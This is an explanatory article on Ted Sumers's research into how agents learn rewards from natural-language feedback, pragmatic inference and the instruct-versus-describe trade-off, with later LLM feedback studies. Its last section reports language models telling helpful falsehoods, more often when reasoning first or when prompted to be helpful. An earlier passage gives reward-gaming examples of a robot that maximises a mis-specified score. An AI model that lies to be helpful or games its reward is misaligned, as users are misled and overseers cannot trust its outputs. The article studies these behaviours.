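# Ted Sumers on learning from language feedback and cognitive architectures for language agents

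## Who Ted Sumers is, and why machines must infer what people want

Theodore (Ted) Sumers is a cognitive scientist and AI researcher who studies how agents can learn from what people say to them. He did his doctorate in computer science at Princeton University and then joined Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. His work with several co-authors includes a 2021 conference paper on inferring what a person wants from their ordinary remarks, a 2022 model of when to tell an agent what to do and when to tell it what you like, and CoALA (2023), a framework for describing agents that reason and act through language.

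Sumers appears to have come to research from industry. Patent Leaderboard's *Theodore Russell Sumers* lists twelve granted patents by an inventor of that name at the ride-hailing company Uber, including ones on simplifying GPS data for map building and working out when a trip has ended. The match with the Princeton researcher rests on the name, which is uncommon. At Princeton his adviser was Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and computer science who builds mathematical models of human thought. Princeton University's *Ted Sumers FPO* (2024), the notice of his thesis defence, gives the date as 24 April 2024 and the title as *Grounding Communication in Real-World Action*. The thesis is half psychology and half engineering, and in the abstract Sumers calls building machines that learn "socially and linguistically" a promising path towards beneficial AI.

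Before the defence, Sumers also interned at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) reports work done there to teach a simulated agent the names of objects it could already pick up. A model trained on images and text from the internet described whatever the agent had just lifted, and the researchers retrained the agent on those descriptions. Its success rate at lifting the object they named rose from 7.1%, about chance, to 64.4%. Griffiths's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists Sumers among his former students as "technical staff, Anthropic".

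### A robot that has to charge somewhere

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, which Sumers, Ho and colleagues wrote in 2020 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, opens with a cleaning robot that illustrates the problem behind the early work. The robot's makers can program some behaviour in advance, such as how to plug into a socket. But whether it should charge in the living room or the kitchen depends on the owner, whose preferences the makers don't know.

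Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn more reward, usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, how full the battery is, who else is in the room), a set of actions (drive, dock, clean), a number of steps, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The reward function gives each action in each state a numerical score. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy earns the most reward on average over the remaining steps.

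In symbols, the value of a state s with h steps to go is

V_h(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V_{h−1}(s′) ],

which is the reward for the best action now plus the average value of wherever that action leads. Suppose that each step of charging earns 6 in the living room and 2 in the kitchen, and that driving from one to the other takes a step and costs 1. With one step left, a robot in the kitchen should charge where it is, since 2 beats −1. With two steps left it should drive, since −1 + 6 = 5 beats 2 + 2 = 4. Nobody had to write down either piece of behaviour. Both follow from the rewards, and this is why so much hangs on getting the rewards right.

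To make the learning problem manageable, Sumers and colleagues use features, which are properties of an action or object that reward can attach to, such as "charging in the living room". They write φ(s, a) for the list of ones and zeros that records which features are present, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them: R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). The weights w are the owner's preferences, which the robot does not know. Using a weighted sum limits the preferences that a given set of features can express. If the owner minds the robot being in the kitchen only while the owner is cooking, separate weights on "kitchen" and "owner cooking" cannot express that, so someone has to add "kitchen while the owner is cooking" as another feature.

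Writing reward weights by hand is difficult because an optimiser maximises the reward exactly as written, and what people forget to include is usually what seemed too obvious to mention. If the owner gives the robot one point for every minute on the living-room charger, its best policy is to stay there and never clean a floor. If the owner instead gives a point for each successful docking, the best policy is to dock, back off and dock again. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives this difficulty as the reason for learning reward functions from people. The paper draws on inverse reward design, in which the agent treats a hand-written reward function as evidence about what its designer meant and stays uncertain about the rest. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on that method, is a co-author of the 2022 paper and was a reader of Sumers's thesis.

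### Learning the reward from people, before 2020

By 2020, researchers had several ways to infer a person's preferences without asking for numbers. Each relies on a theory, sometimes unstated, of what the person is trying to do.

The robot can also learn by watching its owner. If the owner steers it by hand to the living room every evening, a robot using imitation learning copies that policy and goes to the living room when it is evening. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng applied to expert demonstrations in 2004, looks for a reward function under which the owner's actions would have been the best ones available. The robot can then use that function in situations the owner never showed it. Sumers and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that most methods of this kind assume the expert is simply acting optimally, which means the owner makes no mistakes and isn't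 trying to teach the robot anything. Mark Ho, a co-author of both papers, had already worked on demonstrations that people design to be informative. An owner who is teaching might carry the robot slowly past a free socket in the kitchen to point it out, and an algorithm that treated this as ordinary behaviour would wrongly infer that the owner prefers the longer route.

The owner can also reward and punish the robot. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, and COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, convert a person's signals of approval and disapproval into quantities that a reinforcement learning algorithm can use. Both rely on the person scoring behaviour roughly as the algorithm expects, but the 2022 paper cites evidence that people do not typically provide classical reinforcement. A score also carries little information. If the robot gets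 a minus one in the kitchen at six o'clock, the owner could be objecting to the kitchen, the hour, or the fact that the robot was charging while the floor was dirty.

Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people compare behaviours instead. The system shows a person two clips of behaviour, the person picks the better one, and the algorithm fits a reward function to the choices. This assumes that the person judges both clips by the same underlying preferences and usually picks the one that satisfies them more. The system can choose pairs that would reduce its uncertainty, but each answer provides little information. Ten independent yes-or-no preferences allow 1,024 combinations, and telling them apart takes at least ten binary answers, even with perfectly chosen questions and error-free answers.

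Commands, or instructions, are utterances that name an action to take. Research on them is extensive and goes back a long way. Much of it concerns grounding, which here means linking words to things in the task, such as "living room" to a region on the robot's map. Usually the system treats each command as a self-contained statement of what the person wants done, and carries it out. A robot told to go to the living room goes there, but the next evening it is back in the kitchen. Some researchers, including MacGlashan, applied inverse reinforcement learning to commands, but the reward function they inferred was specific to the command and its context. Sumers and colleagues wanted to infer the speaker's general preferences, which would still hold the next day.

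The 2020 paper criticizes most of this work for soliciting only one type of feedback. The person has to demonstrate, score, choose, or command, depending on what the engineer built.

### Two reward functions, one habit

A deeper problem with inverse reinforcement learning is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind won't fix this. The owner who steers the robot to the living room every evening might have two chargers, one there and one in the kitchen, and might also cook every evening. Under reward function A, the owner likes the robot to charge in the living room and has no other preferences about it. Under reward function B, the owner doesn't care where the robot charges as long as it isn't underfoot in the kitchen during cooking.

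| Where and when the robot charges | Reward under A | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|
| Living room, evening | +1 | 0 |
| Kitchen, evening, owner cooking | 0 | −1 |
| Living room, night | +1 | 0 |
| Kitchen, night, nobody there | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom, evening | 0 | 0 |

On any evening, the living room beats the kitchen by exactly one point under both A and B, so a year of evenings gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Allowing for an owner who makes occasional mistakes doesn't help if the chance of a mistake depends on how much is at stake, because the same amount is at stake in both. A reward function that gives zero to everything is also consistent with anything the owner could do, because it makes every policy equally good.

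The ambiguity matters because A and B recommend different things once circumstances change. At night, the robot should still go to the living room under A, while under B it can use whichever charger is nearer. If the living-room charger breaks and the owner installs one in the bedroom, the robot should stay out of the kitchen during dinner under B, while A gives it no reason to prefer either remaining charger. So a robot could predict its owner's habits perfectly and still do the wrong thing the first time something unusual happens.

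One remedy is to let the robot ask. Another is for the robot to assume that the person is trying to teach, which lets it draw stronger conclusions from the same actions. A third is for the owner to talk. The sentence "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", an example from the 2020 paper, gives the robot information about the difference between A and B that a year of steering did not, because it puts a negative value on the robot and the owner being in the kitchen together.

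Speech does not always make clear what a person wants. Two other remarks from the same example, "Great job" and "You should have gone to the living room", fit A and B equally well. Words also depend on a shared view of the world. The earliest entry in the bibliography *Theodore R. Sumers* is a 2020 conference paper whose title gives its finding, that demonstration is "more robust to changes in shared perception than explanation". Sumers's later thesis experiments, however, favoured language for conveying abstract rules. Which result matters more for the robot depends on whether it and its owner perceive the house in the same way.

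### What listeners add to words

People infer more from a sentence than its literal meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how they do this in his 1975 essay *Logic and Conversation*. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them and therefore following certain maxims, such as giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity) and being relevant (relation). They can then ask why the speaker chose these words over others, and draw conclusions from the answer. Pragmatics is the study of such inferences.

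In 2022, Sumers and colleagues worked through the textbook case, in which Alice tells Bob, "I ate some of the cookies." This is literally true whether she ate one cookie or all of them, but Bob understands that she left a few. If she had eaten them all, a helpful Alice would have used the more precise word "all," so Bob can infer that she probably didn't.

A small example shows how much this inference can change a listener's belief. Alice has eaten from a plate of three, and Bob at first thinks she is equally likely to have eaten one, two or three. A literal listener, who uses only the explicit meaning of what a speaker says, hears "some" and still gives each possibility a probability of one in three. In this example, Alice chooses between true sentences in proportion to the probability a literal listener would give the truth after hearing each one. If she ate all three, that probability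 is 1 for "all" and one in three for "some", so she says "some" only a quarter of the time. If she ate one or two, "some" is her only true option. A pragmatic listener, who also draws conclusions from what the speaker chose to say or leave out, therefore weighs the three cases at 1, 1 and ¼, and the probability that the plate is empty drops from one in three to one in nine.

The same reasoning would help the robot. If its owner says "Not in the kitchen while I'm cooking", the literal meaning rules out the kitchen only during cooking. But the owner could have just said "Not in the kitchen", so the extra words probably mean that the kitchen is fine at night, which is what A and B disagreed about.

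Inferences like this can go wrong when the listener misunderstands the speaker, a risk the 2022 paper discusses. If Alice is being evasive about the cookies, or left the room before the plate was empty, Bob's conclusion is wrong even though his reasoning is sound. An owner who speaks carelessly could mislead a pragmatic robot in ways that would not mislead a literal one.

In their 2022 survey of the field, *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, Fried, Tomlin and colleagues argue that large language models will need similar skills to deal naturally with people. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write and answer in ordinary language. The learners that Sumers and his co-authors built in 2020 did not use one.

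## Learning rewards from free-form feedback, 2020–2021

The owner of the charging robot might praise it, tell it where it should have gone, or complain about finding it in the kitchen. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers and colleagues wanted one method that could learn from all of these without restricting how the owner talked. Their method converts each remark into a number for how favourable it is, called its sentiment, and a list of the features it refers to. It then looks for reward weights that would explain the sentiment, much as inverse reinforcement learning looks for weights that would explain a person's actions.

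### What a remark is about

Measuring the sentiment is fairly easy. VADER, an existing program designed for social media posts, gives text a score between −1 and 1, which the researchers multiplied by 30. "Keep it up excellent" scores +17 and "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16.

Identifying the features is harder, since "Great job" doesn't mention any. Drawing on research into how teachers talk to students, Sumers and colleagues distinguish three forms of feedback. Evaluative feedback, such as "Great job", is about what the learner just did, so the method attaches the sentiment to the features of those actions. Imperative feedback, such as "You should have gone to the living room", is about something the learner could have done. It comes too late to follow, but it still indicates what the speaker likes, so the method attaches the sentiment to the features of that action. Descriptive feedback,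 such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", names the features directly. It is usually more precise than praise, which applies to everything the learner just did.

The method assumes that praise is about actions, but a teacher might instead be reacting to what the learner seems to want. If the robot heads for the living room and finds the charger broken, the owner may still say "good", meaning the robot had the right idea. Sumers and colleagues mentioned this alternative theory of teaching in a footnote but did not build a learner on it.

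### A game with coloured shapes

To study how people give unrestricted feedback, the researchers recruited 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them as teachers and learners for ten rounds of a game. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen with 20 objects, five in each corner. The learner had time to reach only one corner, where there were 31 ways to take at least one of the five objects, so across the four corners there were 124 possible sets of objects to collect.

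Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, but the learner saw only its colour and shape. The teacher also saw the points, and could type as many messages as they liked after each round. Colour determined whether an object was good or bad, and shape determined how good or how bad, so for one teacher a pink square might be worth 8 to 10 points and a pink triangle only 1 to 3. Separate weights for "pink" and "square" could not add up to values like these, so each of the nine combinations of colour and shape had its own weight. Shuffling the colours and shapes gave 36 different reward functions.

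The 104 pairs played 1,040 rounds. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of them, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%, and a round could contain more than one form. These figures are estimates from a classifier that the researchers trained on 685 hand-labelled utterances from pilot games. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as their learners improved. The trend briefly reversed in the sixth round, when learners did badly.

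Imperatives were probably rare because, in this game, listing the best objects in a corner takes more effort than saying that pink squares are good. An owner whose robot has only two chargers might well give more commands and fewer descriptions. Some teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages, and some learners ignored their teachers. The researchers kept these pairs in the data because real users will behave the same way.

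### From sentiment to reward weights

The learner stores the features of a remark as a list f, scaled so that its entries add up to one, and assumes that

sentiment = f · w + noise,

where w is the list of reward weights. It starts with an estimate of 0 for every weight and a variance of 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of only 0.5, so the learner takes each remark almost at face value. After a remark with sentiment ζ, Bayesian linear regression changes the estimates to

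w_new = w + Σf · (ζ − f · w) / (f · Σf + 0.5).

The term ζ − f · w is the difference between the sentiment the learner heard and the sentiment it expected. Σ is a table of how uncertain the learner is about each weight and how those uncertainties are linked.

Suppose the teacher's first message is "The light-blue squares are high valued", which has a sentiment of +13. The message involves only one feature, so f · Σf is 25, and the estimate for blue squares moves from 0 to 25/25.5 × 13, or about 12.7. The variance for that weight drops from 25 to about 0.5.

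Praise is harder to interpret. Suppose instead that the learner brings back two pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher's response has a sentiment of +17. Now f is ⅔ for pink squares and ⅓ for yellow circles, and f · Σf is 25 × (4/9 + 1/9), or about 13.9. The estimate rises to about 19.7 for pink squares and about 9.8 for yellow circles. The teacher may have been pleased in spite of the yellow circle, but the learner cannot tell and gives it a third of the credit.

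A later description can correct the mistake. If the teacher adds that yellow circles are bad, with a sentiment of −16, the estimate for yellow circles falls to about −15.4. The estimate for pink squares also rises, from 19.7 to about 31.8, although the teacher did not mention them, because the learner now attributes the earlier praise to them instead of the yellow circle. These estimates are well outside the game's range of −10 to 10, but this matters little because scaling all the weights equally does not change which haul ranks highest.

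To choose a haul, the learner draws a set of weights at random from its current beliefs and takes the objects with the highest total. This makes it try different hauls early on, when it is uncertain about most objects.

### Three artificial learners

The literal learner follows only this procedure. It splits messages at punctuation marks, classifies each piece as evaluative, imperative or descriptive, and uses hand-written word lists to find the features, so "magenta", "purple" and "violet" all count as pink. It also looks for mentions of corners, so it applies the sentiment of "Top left would have been better" to everything in the top-left corner, including any objects that the teacher would have left there.

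The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions based on Grice's maxims. One is that a remark with no detectable sentiment is mildly positive. Teachers often typed just "pink circles" to mean that pink circles are good. The pragmatic learner assigns this remark a sentiment of +15, which raises the estimated value of pink circles from zero to about 14.7. A sentiment of zero would leave the estimate at zero and reduce the uncertainty around it.

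The other assumption is that people talk about what matters, so features they don't mention are probably not worth pursuing. After every update, the pragmatic learner makes a second one with a sentiment of −30 for all the features the remark did not concern. This is reasonable after "pink squares are great" but harder to justify after "yellow circles are bad". The rule then lowers the value of blue squares, although the remark gives no reason to avoid them. Sumers and colleagues used these shortcuts instead of a full model of how speakers choose their words, which they left for later work.

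The neural network takes the words of a message and the learner's haul as input and outputs nine reward weights, without word lists or a built-in distinction between forms of feedback. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds from the human games. To enlarge this small dataset, they replayed each round under all 36 reward functions, swapping the colour and shape words to match. They compare this training stage to training a cleaning robot at the factory before it meets its owner. The network learned to interpret praise in light of the haul and to connect words like "pink" with pink objects regardless of the haul. It mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in the training data.

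### How well they learned

Another 148 people, recruited through a different site, each taught one of the three programs. The score is the percentage of the best possible points, averaged over ten rounds. The researchers also replayed feedback from the human games to the programs. In a separate test, they gave the programs only descriptions, drawn from many teachers, and scored them on 100 other levels.

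| Learner | Replayed feedback | Live teacher | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | – |

With live teachers, the pragmatic learner came within 1.5 points of the human learners, though the comparison is uneven. Human learners saw their score after each round, which gave them information about the rewards that the programs never received. But they also had to steer under a time limit, while the programs only had to choose a haul.

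There is fairly good evidence that the pragmatic assumptions helped. A statistical model of all the games estimated their advantage over the literal learner at 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). They helped most with descriptions. Sumers and colleagues also conclude that the two sentiment-based learners together did better than the neural network, but that analysis combines live games with replays, where the network did worst. With live teachers, the network and the literal learner performed about equally well. The network did much better when its feedback came from many people, so the habits of individual teachers may have hurt its performance.

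It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a house. Word lists are practical when there are three colours, three shapes and four corners, but an owner can refer to a kitchen in too many ways to list. The game also requires no planning, because each round is a single choice among 124 hauls. The programs knew in advance which features could matter and assumed a haul's value was the sum of its parts, so they could not have learned that someone wants one pink square but not two.

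The researchers also chose the −30 for unmentioned features by grid search, trying many values and keeping the one that worked best. That value suits a game in which most objects are distractions. In a house, it would teach the robot to avoid everything its owner had not mentioned. Testing with new teachers guards against tuning the rules to particular people, but not against tuning them to this game, which the new teachers also played.

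### Feedback and language models in 2025 and 2026

Language models can now replace the word lists. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from a driver who nudges the steering wheel and speaks at the same time. One call to a language model identifies the features the remark concerns, and another proposes how much to change each feature's weight and how confident to be in the change. A Bayesian update then combines these proposals with the nudge, relying more on the nudge when the words are vague. Much as in 2020, the system separates what a remark is about from how it should change the rewards, and the reward is still a weighted sum of features that somebody chose beforehand.

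On a simulated road with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with this system and 0.59 with nudges alone, although the 0.08 varied a lot with the wording. In simulation, words did nearly as well when the nudge was not added to the update, but with 15 non-expert drivers, the combination had significantly lower error than either alone. Abi Nader and colleagues explain that the simulated remarks matched the system's features neatly, while real people said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any of them.

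*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses missing features. When someone tells a robot carrying coffee not to spill it on their laptop, a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover other electronics, and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. In navigation tests that needed all three kinds of edit, the robot scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features. Because the system learns the weights from demonstrations, it ignores the part of a remark like "Stay even further away from the laptop" that concerns how much the feature matters. The 2020 learners could learn weights from language, but not new features.

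Chatbots usually learn from feedback without an explicit list of reward weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback that changes a model's answer during a conversation from feedback that changes the model through training. The effect of the first kind ends with the conversation unless the system keeps a memory of past conversations.

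Models can misunderstand feedback even within a conversation. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user responds to a long explanation with "be concise". One leading model shortened the explanation. Another promised to be concise from then on but left the explanation as it was, which is a failure of pragmatics more than of vocabulary. The researchers also tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard problems, with a teacher model that knew the answer and gave hints after each mistake. All four still failed on many problems after several hints. Rewarding a model for reaching the right answer with the help of hints improved its ability to use them. After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test, and a smaller model trained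 only on mathematics also made better use of feedback on code.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains models on users' replies to their answers. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that they wanted only one word. The method shows the same model the complaint and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each word of its original answer. If the probability of a word falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the training signal is the logarithm of 0.05/0.5, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. Words that become more probable get a positive signal. A change of subject produces almost no signal, so the method needs neither a sentiment score nor a classifier for forms of feedback.

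After training on 14,000 real conversations, the open model Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. An earlier project had selected these conversations because they contained feedback. With a random sample of the same size, the score rose only to 50.7%, and performance on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. Personalization had larger effects. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a smaller model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, though another language model both simulated the user and judged the answers.

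Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, this training increases the user's hidden reward. It therefore has the same goal as the 2020 learners, but it does not represent the reward explicitly, which makes its mistakes harder to find. Anyone could inspect the nine weights in the shape game and see that the learner had wrongly credited yellow circles, whereas what a chatbot learns from its users is spread across billions of parameters. The researchers warn that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish such feedback from honest corrections.

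## When to instruct and when to describe, 2021–2026

Teachers in the shape game seldom gave commands, probably because naming a colour took less effort than listing objects. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues give a more general account of when people choose each kind of language. An instruction helps only where the action it names is available, while describing how good or bad a feature is helps wherever that feature appears. For example, an owner standing next to a robot can tell it to go to the living room, but if they are leaving for a month, they do better to explain what is wrong with the kitchen.

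### Picking mushrooms

In the researchers' example, a guide advises tourists picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the points for its colour and its texture, and only the guide knows the points. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth 1, solid 0 and striped −1. Values range from 3 for spotted green to −3 for striped blue. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, so there are 84 possible patches, and a tourist takes one mushroom from each patch they visit.

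This is a contextual bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, each option's features determine its reward, and the choice does not affect which options come next. Like the shape game, it requires no planning, so the researchers could study reward learning by itself.

The guide can give each tourist either one of nine instructions, such as "take the spotted red one", or one of 30 descriptions, which give a feature a value from −2 to 2, such as "blue is −2". A literal listener obeys an instruction if the named mushroom is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. After a description, it gives the feature the stated value, treats every other feature as worth zero on average, and usually picks the mushroom with the highest total.

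### What a helpful guide would say

To predict the guide's choice, the researchers adapted the Rational Speech Acts framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. The earlier calculation about Alice and the cookies was a small example of it. The framework starts with a literal listener and adds a speaker who chooses an utterance u, given the true state of the world w, with probability

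P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w)).

U is how useful the utterance would be if heard by the literal listener, and β is how reliably the speaker picks the most useful utterance. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer the world w from the utterance u: P(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) · P(w).

In most models of this kind, U measures how much the utterance tells the listener about the world. But information can be useless. As Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, point out, someone warning a friend who is about to step into a busy street could be just as informative by mentioning a passing cloud as by mentioning a car. The 2022 model therefore defines U as the reward the listener goes on to earn:

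U = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward.

H is the horizon, the number of choices the listener will make after the utterance. The present reward is what the listener can expect from the patch in front of it, and the future reward is the average it can expect from a patch that neither it nor the speaker has seen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instruction would earn the tourist 2.0 points in this patch and 0.2 in each later patch, while a description would earn 1.5 now and 0.8 in each later patch. If the tourist visits only this patch, the instruction is better. Over two patches, the description is slightly better, averaging 1.15 points per patch against 1.10, and over four it averages 0.98 against 0.65.

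Under the game's rules, instructions carry over poorly to later patches. An instruction to take a mushroom worth r points is worth only r/4 in an average later patch, because the mushroom is there a third of the time and the tourist otherwise picks at random. Even "take the spotted green one" is worth 0.75 points per later patch, compared with 1.28 for "green is +2". In one patch, the researchers' simulated guide told the tourist to take a spotted red mushroom when the horizon was short, warned against blue when it was longer, and talked about green at long horizons, although the patch contained nothing green. Instructions do better relative to descriptions when each patch holds more mushrooms, because a single description is then less likely to pick out the best one.

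### The risk of reading too much into a remark

A pragmatic listener can learn more than the guide says. If the guide says "green is +2", the listener infers that no texture is likely to be worth as much as 2 or as little as −2, since the guide would have mentioned an extreme texture. If the guide says "take the spotted red one", the listener looks for point values that would make this good advice. How far it should generalize depends on the guide's horizon, since a guide thinking only about this patch may have chosen spotted red because the alternatives were blue.

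Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already warned about inferences that depend on the speaker's intent. In their example, a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and sees a person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes the person isn't trying to teach, and that someone who allows walking on the grass would take either route half the time. If it starts at even odds, it concludes that there is still a one-in-three chance the grass is allowed. A pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching and would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so it rules the grass out. If the person was merely walking home, that conclusion is false.

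Milli and Dragan proved that when the person and the robot share the same payoff, treating a non-teacher as a teacher is at least as bad as taking a teacher literally. First, a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't, because teaching is by definition an improvement for that robot. Second, a literal robot is by definition the best partner for a person who doesn't teach, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, cannot help.

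Milli and Dragan's data, demonstrations from 60 people who had walked through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, were even less favorable to the pedagogic robot. The literal robot did slightly better even with people told to teach, although the difference was not significant. Only 70% of those people fitted the teaching model better than the non-teaching one. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. Milli and Dragan also showed that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse for inferring what they want.

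Sumers and colleagues nevertheless chose a similar remedy. Their listener treats the horizon as unknown and infers it together with the rewards:

P(w | u) ∝ Σ_H P_S(u | w, H) · P(H) · P(w).

Suppose that guides with a horizon of one give instructions 80% of the time and guides with a horizon of four only 20%. A listener that starts at even odds and hears an instruction will think the guide is four times as likely to have a horizon of one, and so to be considering only this patch, as a horizon of four. It will therefore draw cautious conclusions about other patches. A description suggests the longer horizon. This may be why the remedy had a better chance of working here than with the tiles, where people could only walk and had no separate way to express general lessons.

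### Testing the idea on people

The researchers recruited 119 people online to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances. The guide saw one patch and knew whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more, giving horizons of 1, 2 and 4. Menus offered the nine instructions and 16 descriptions. Guides never learned how their tourists fared, so they had to rely on their judgment of what would help.

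Participants mostly gave instructions at a horizon of one and descriptions at longer horizons, as the model predicts. Individual habits varied, but 93 of the 99 participants used both. The researchers then gave the utterances to several artificial listeners and calculated how many points each would earn in an average future patch, where a listener with perfect knowledge would earn 1.75.

They also let the listeners go on to learn from their own picks and measured their regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always making the best choice.

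| Listener | Future reward per patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, own experience only | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one that knew it, presumably because people did not follow the theory exactly even when the experimenters had set their horizon. On regret, the listener that knew the horizon did best, also by a small margin. Even the listeners that assumed a fixed horizon, and were therefore often wrong, beat the literal one, which looks like a good answer to Milli and Dragan.

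An appendix makes the answer less convincing. Pragmatic inference added 0.42 points per patch on the 1,203 instructions but lost 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions, so its overall advantage comes entirely from instructions. The literal listener is a weak baseline there. When told to take the spotted red mushroom, it learns nothing about any other spotted mushroom. About 57% of the instructions named something other than the best kind, and the literal listener kept taking the named kind even after its own experience pointed to a better one. Based on the same figures, a listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97, more than any listener in the table.

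### Useful exaggerations

The loss on descriptions comes from wrongly assuming that speakers care only about the listener's reward. Suppose a patch has a spotted red mushroom, worth 1, and two blue ones, worth −2 and −3. If the guide truthfully says "spotted is +1", the model's literal listener picks the red mushroom 91% of the time and earns 0.68 points on average. If the guide falsely says "spotted is +2", the figures rise to 99.5% and 0.98. A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward will therefore exaggerate, so a pragmatic listener who hears "+1" seriously considers that the true value may be different. But the people in the experiment almost always told the truth, so the listener doubted them needlessly. The attention checks had screened out people who repeatedly chose false values, but this probably matters little because the true value was also the helpful one on those trials.

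Sumers and colleagues had found the tendency to exaggerate in their 2021 simulations, which used the same point values. A speaker who cared only about giving the listener true beliefs earned the listener 0.54 points per patch. A speaker who cared about rewards in the current patch told the truth 36% of the time, which earned the listener 1.28 points in that patch but only 0.52 across all patches, because the exaggerations were misleading elsewhere. When this second speaker had to consider all nine mushrooms at once, it told the truth 53% of the time, and a version that always chose the most rewarding utterance chose a true one, "green is +2". Considering more mushrooms therefore favors honesty, but not strongly enough to explain why people were honest nearly all the time.

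A better explanation is that people value truth as well as results. Sumers, Ho and colleagues tested this with a new signalling game in two experiments, reported in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (2023). Participants tried to give listeners both true beliefs and good outcomes. When the two conflicted, they made a graded trade-off instead of always putting one first.

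### Honest and helpful language models

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, put language models in the guide's place. They scored an utterance as

λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty,

where helpfulness is the listener's expected reward and honesty is 1 for a true utterance and −1 for a false one. A λ of 0 means that only honesty counts, and a λ of 1 that only helpfulness does. In the patch with the spotted red mushroom, the exaggeration gains 0.30 points of helpfulness and loses 2 of honesty, so it comes out ahead only if λ is above about 0.87.

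The researchers tested seven models, now several generations old, and estimated λ from their choices. They could compare two of the models before and after training on human preferences, and the training made both more honest and more helpful. When asked to reason in writing before answering, most models told more falsehoods, typically helpful ones, and λ rose from 0.50 to 0.85 in one version of Mixtral and from 0.68 to 0.90 in Llama 2's chat version. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo told the truth every time and were still generally helpful, so the task did not require lying.

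In a second experiment, the models could only make a given statement or stay silent. GPT-4 Turbo would not make false statements until the prompt told it to focus on being helpful. It then became more likely to make a false statement the more helpful the statement was, roughly as people do without such a prompt. This fits with the honesty of the human guides in 2022, who could nearly always find something true and useful to say. People who must choose between a helpful falsehood and silence sometimes choose the falsehood. When Liu and colleagues replaced the mushrooms with houses and restaurant meals, the GPT models favoured honesty more strongly.

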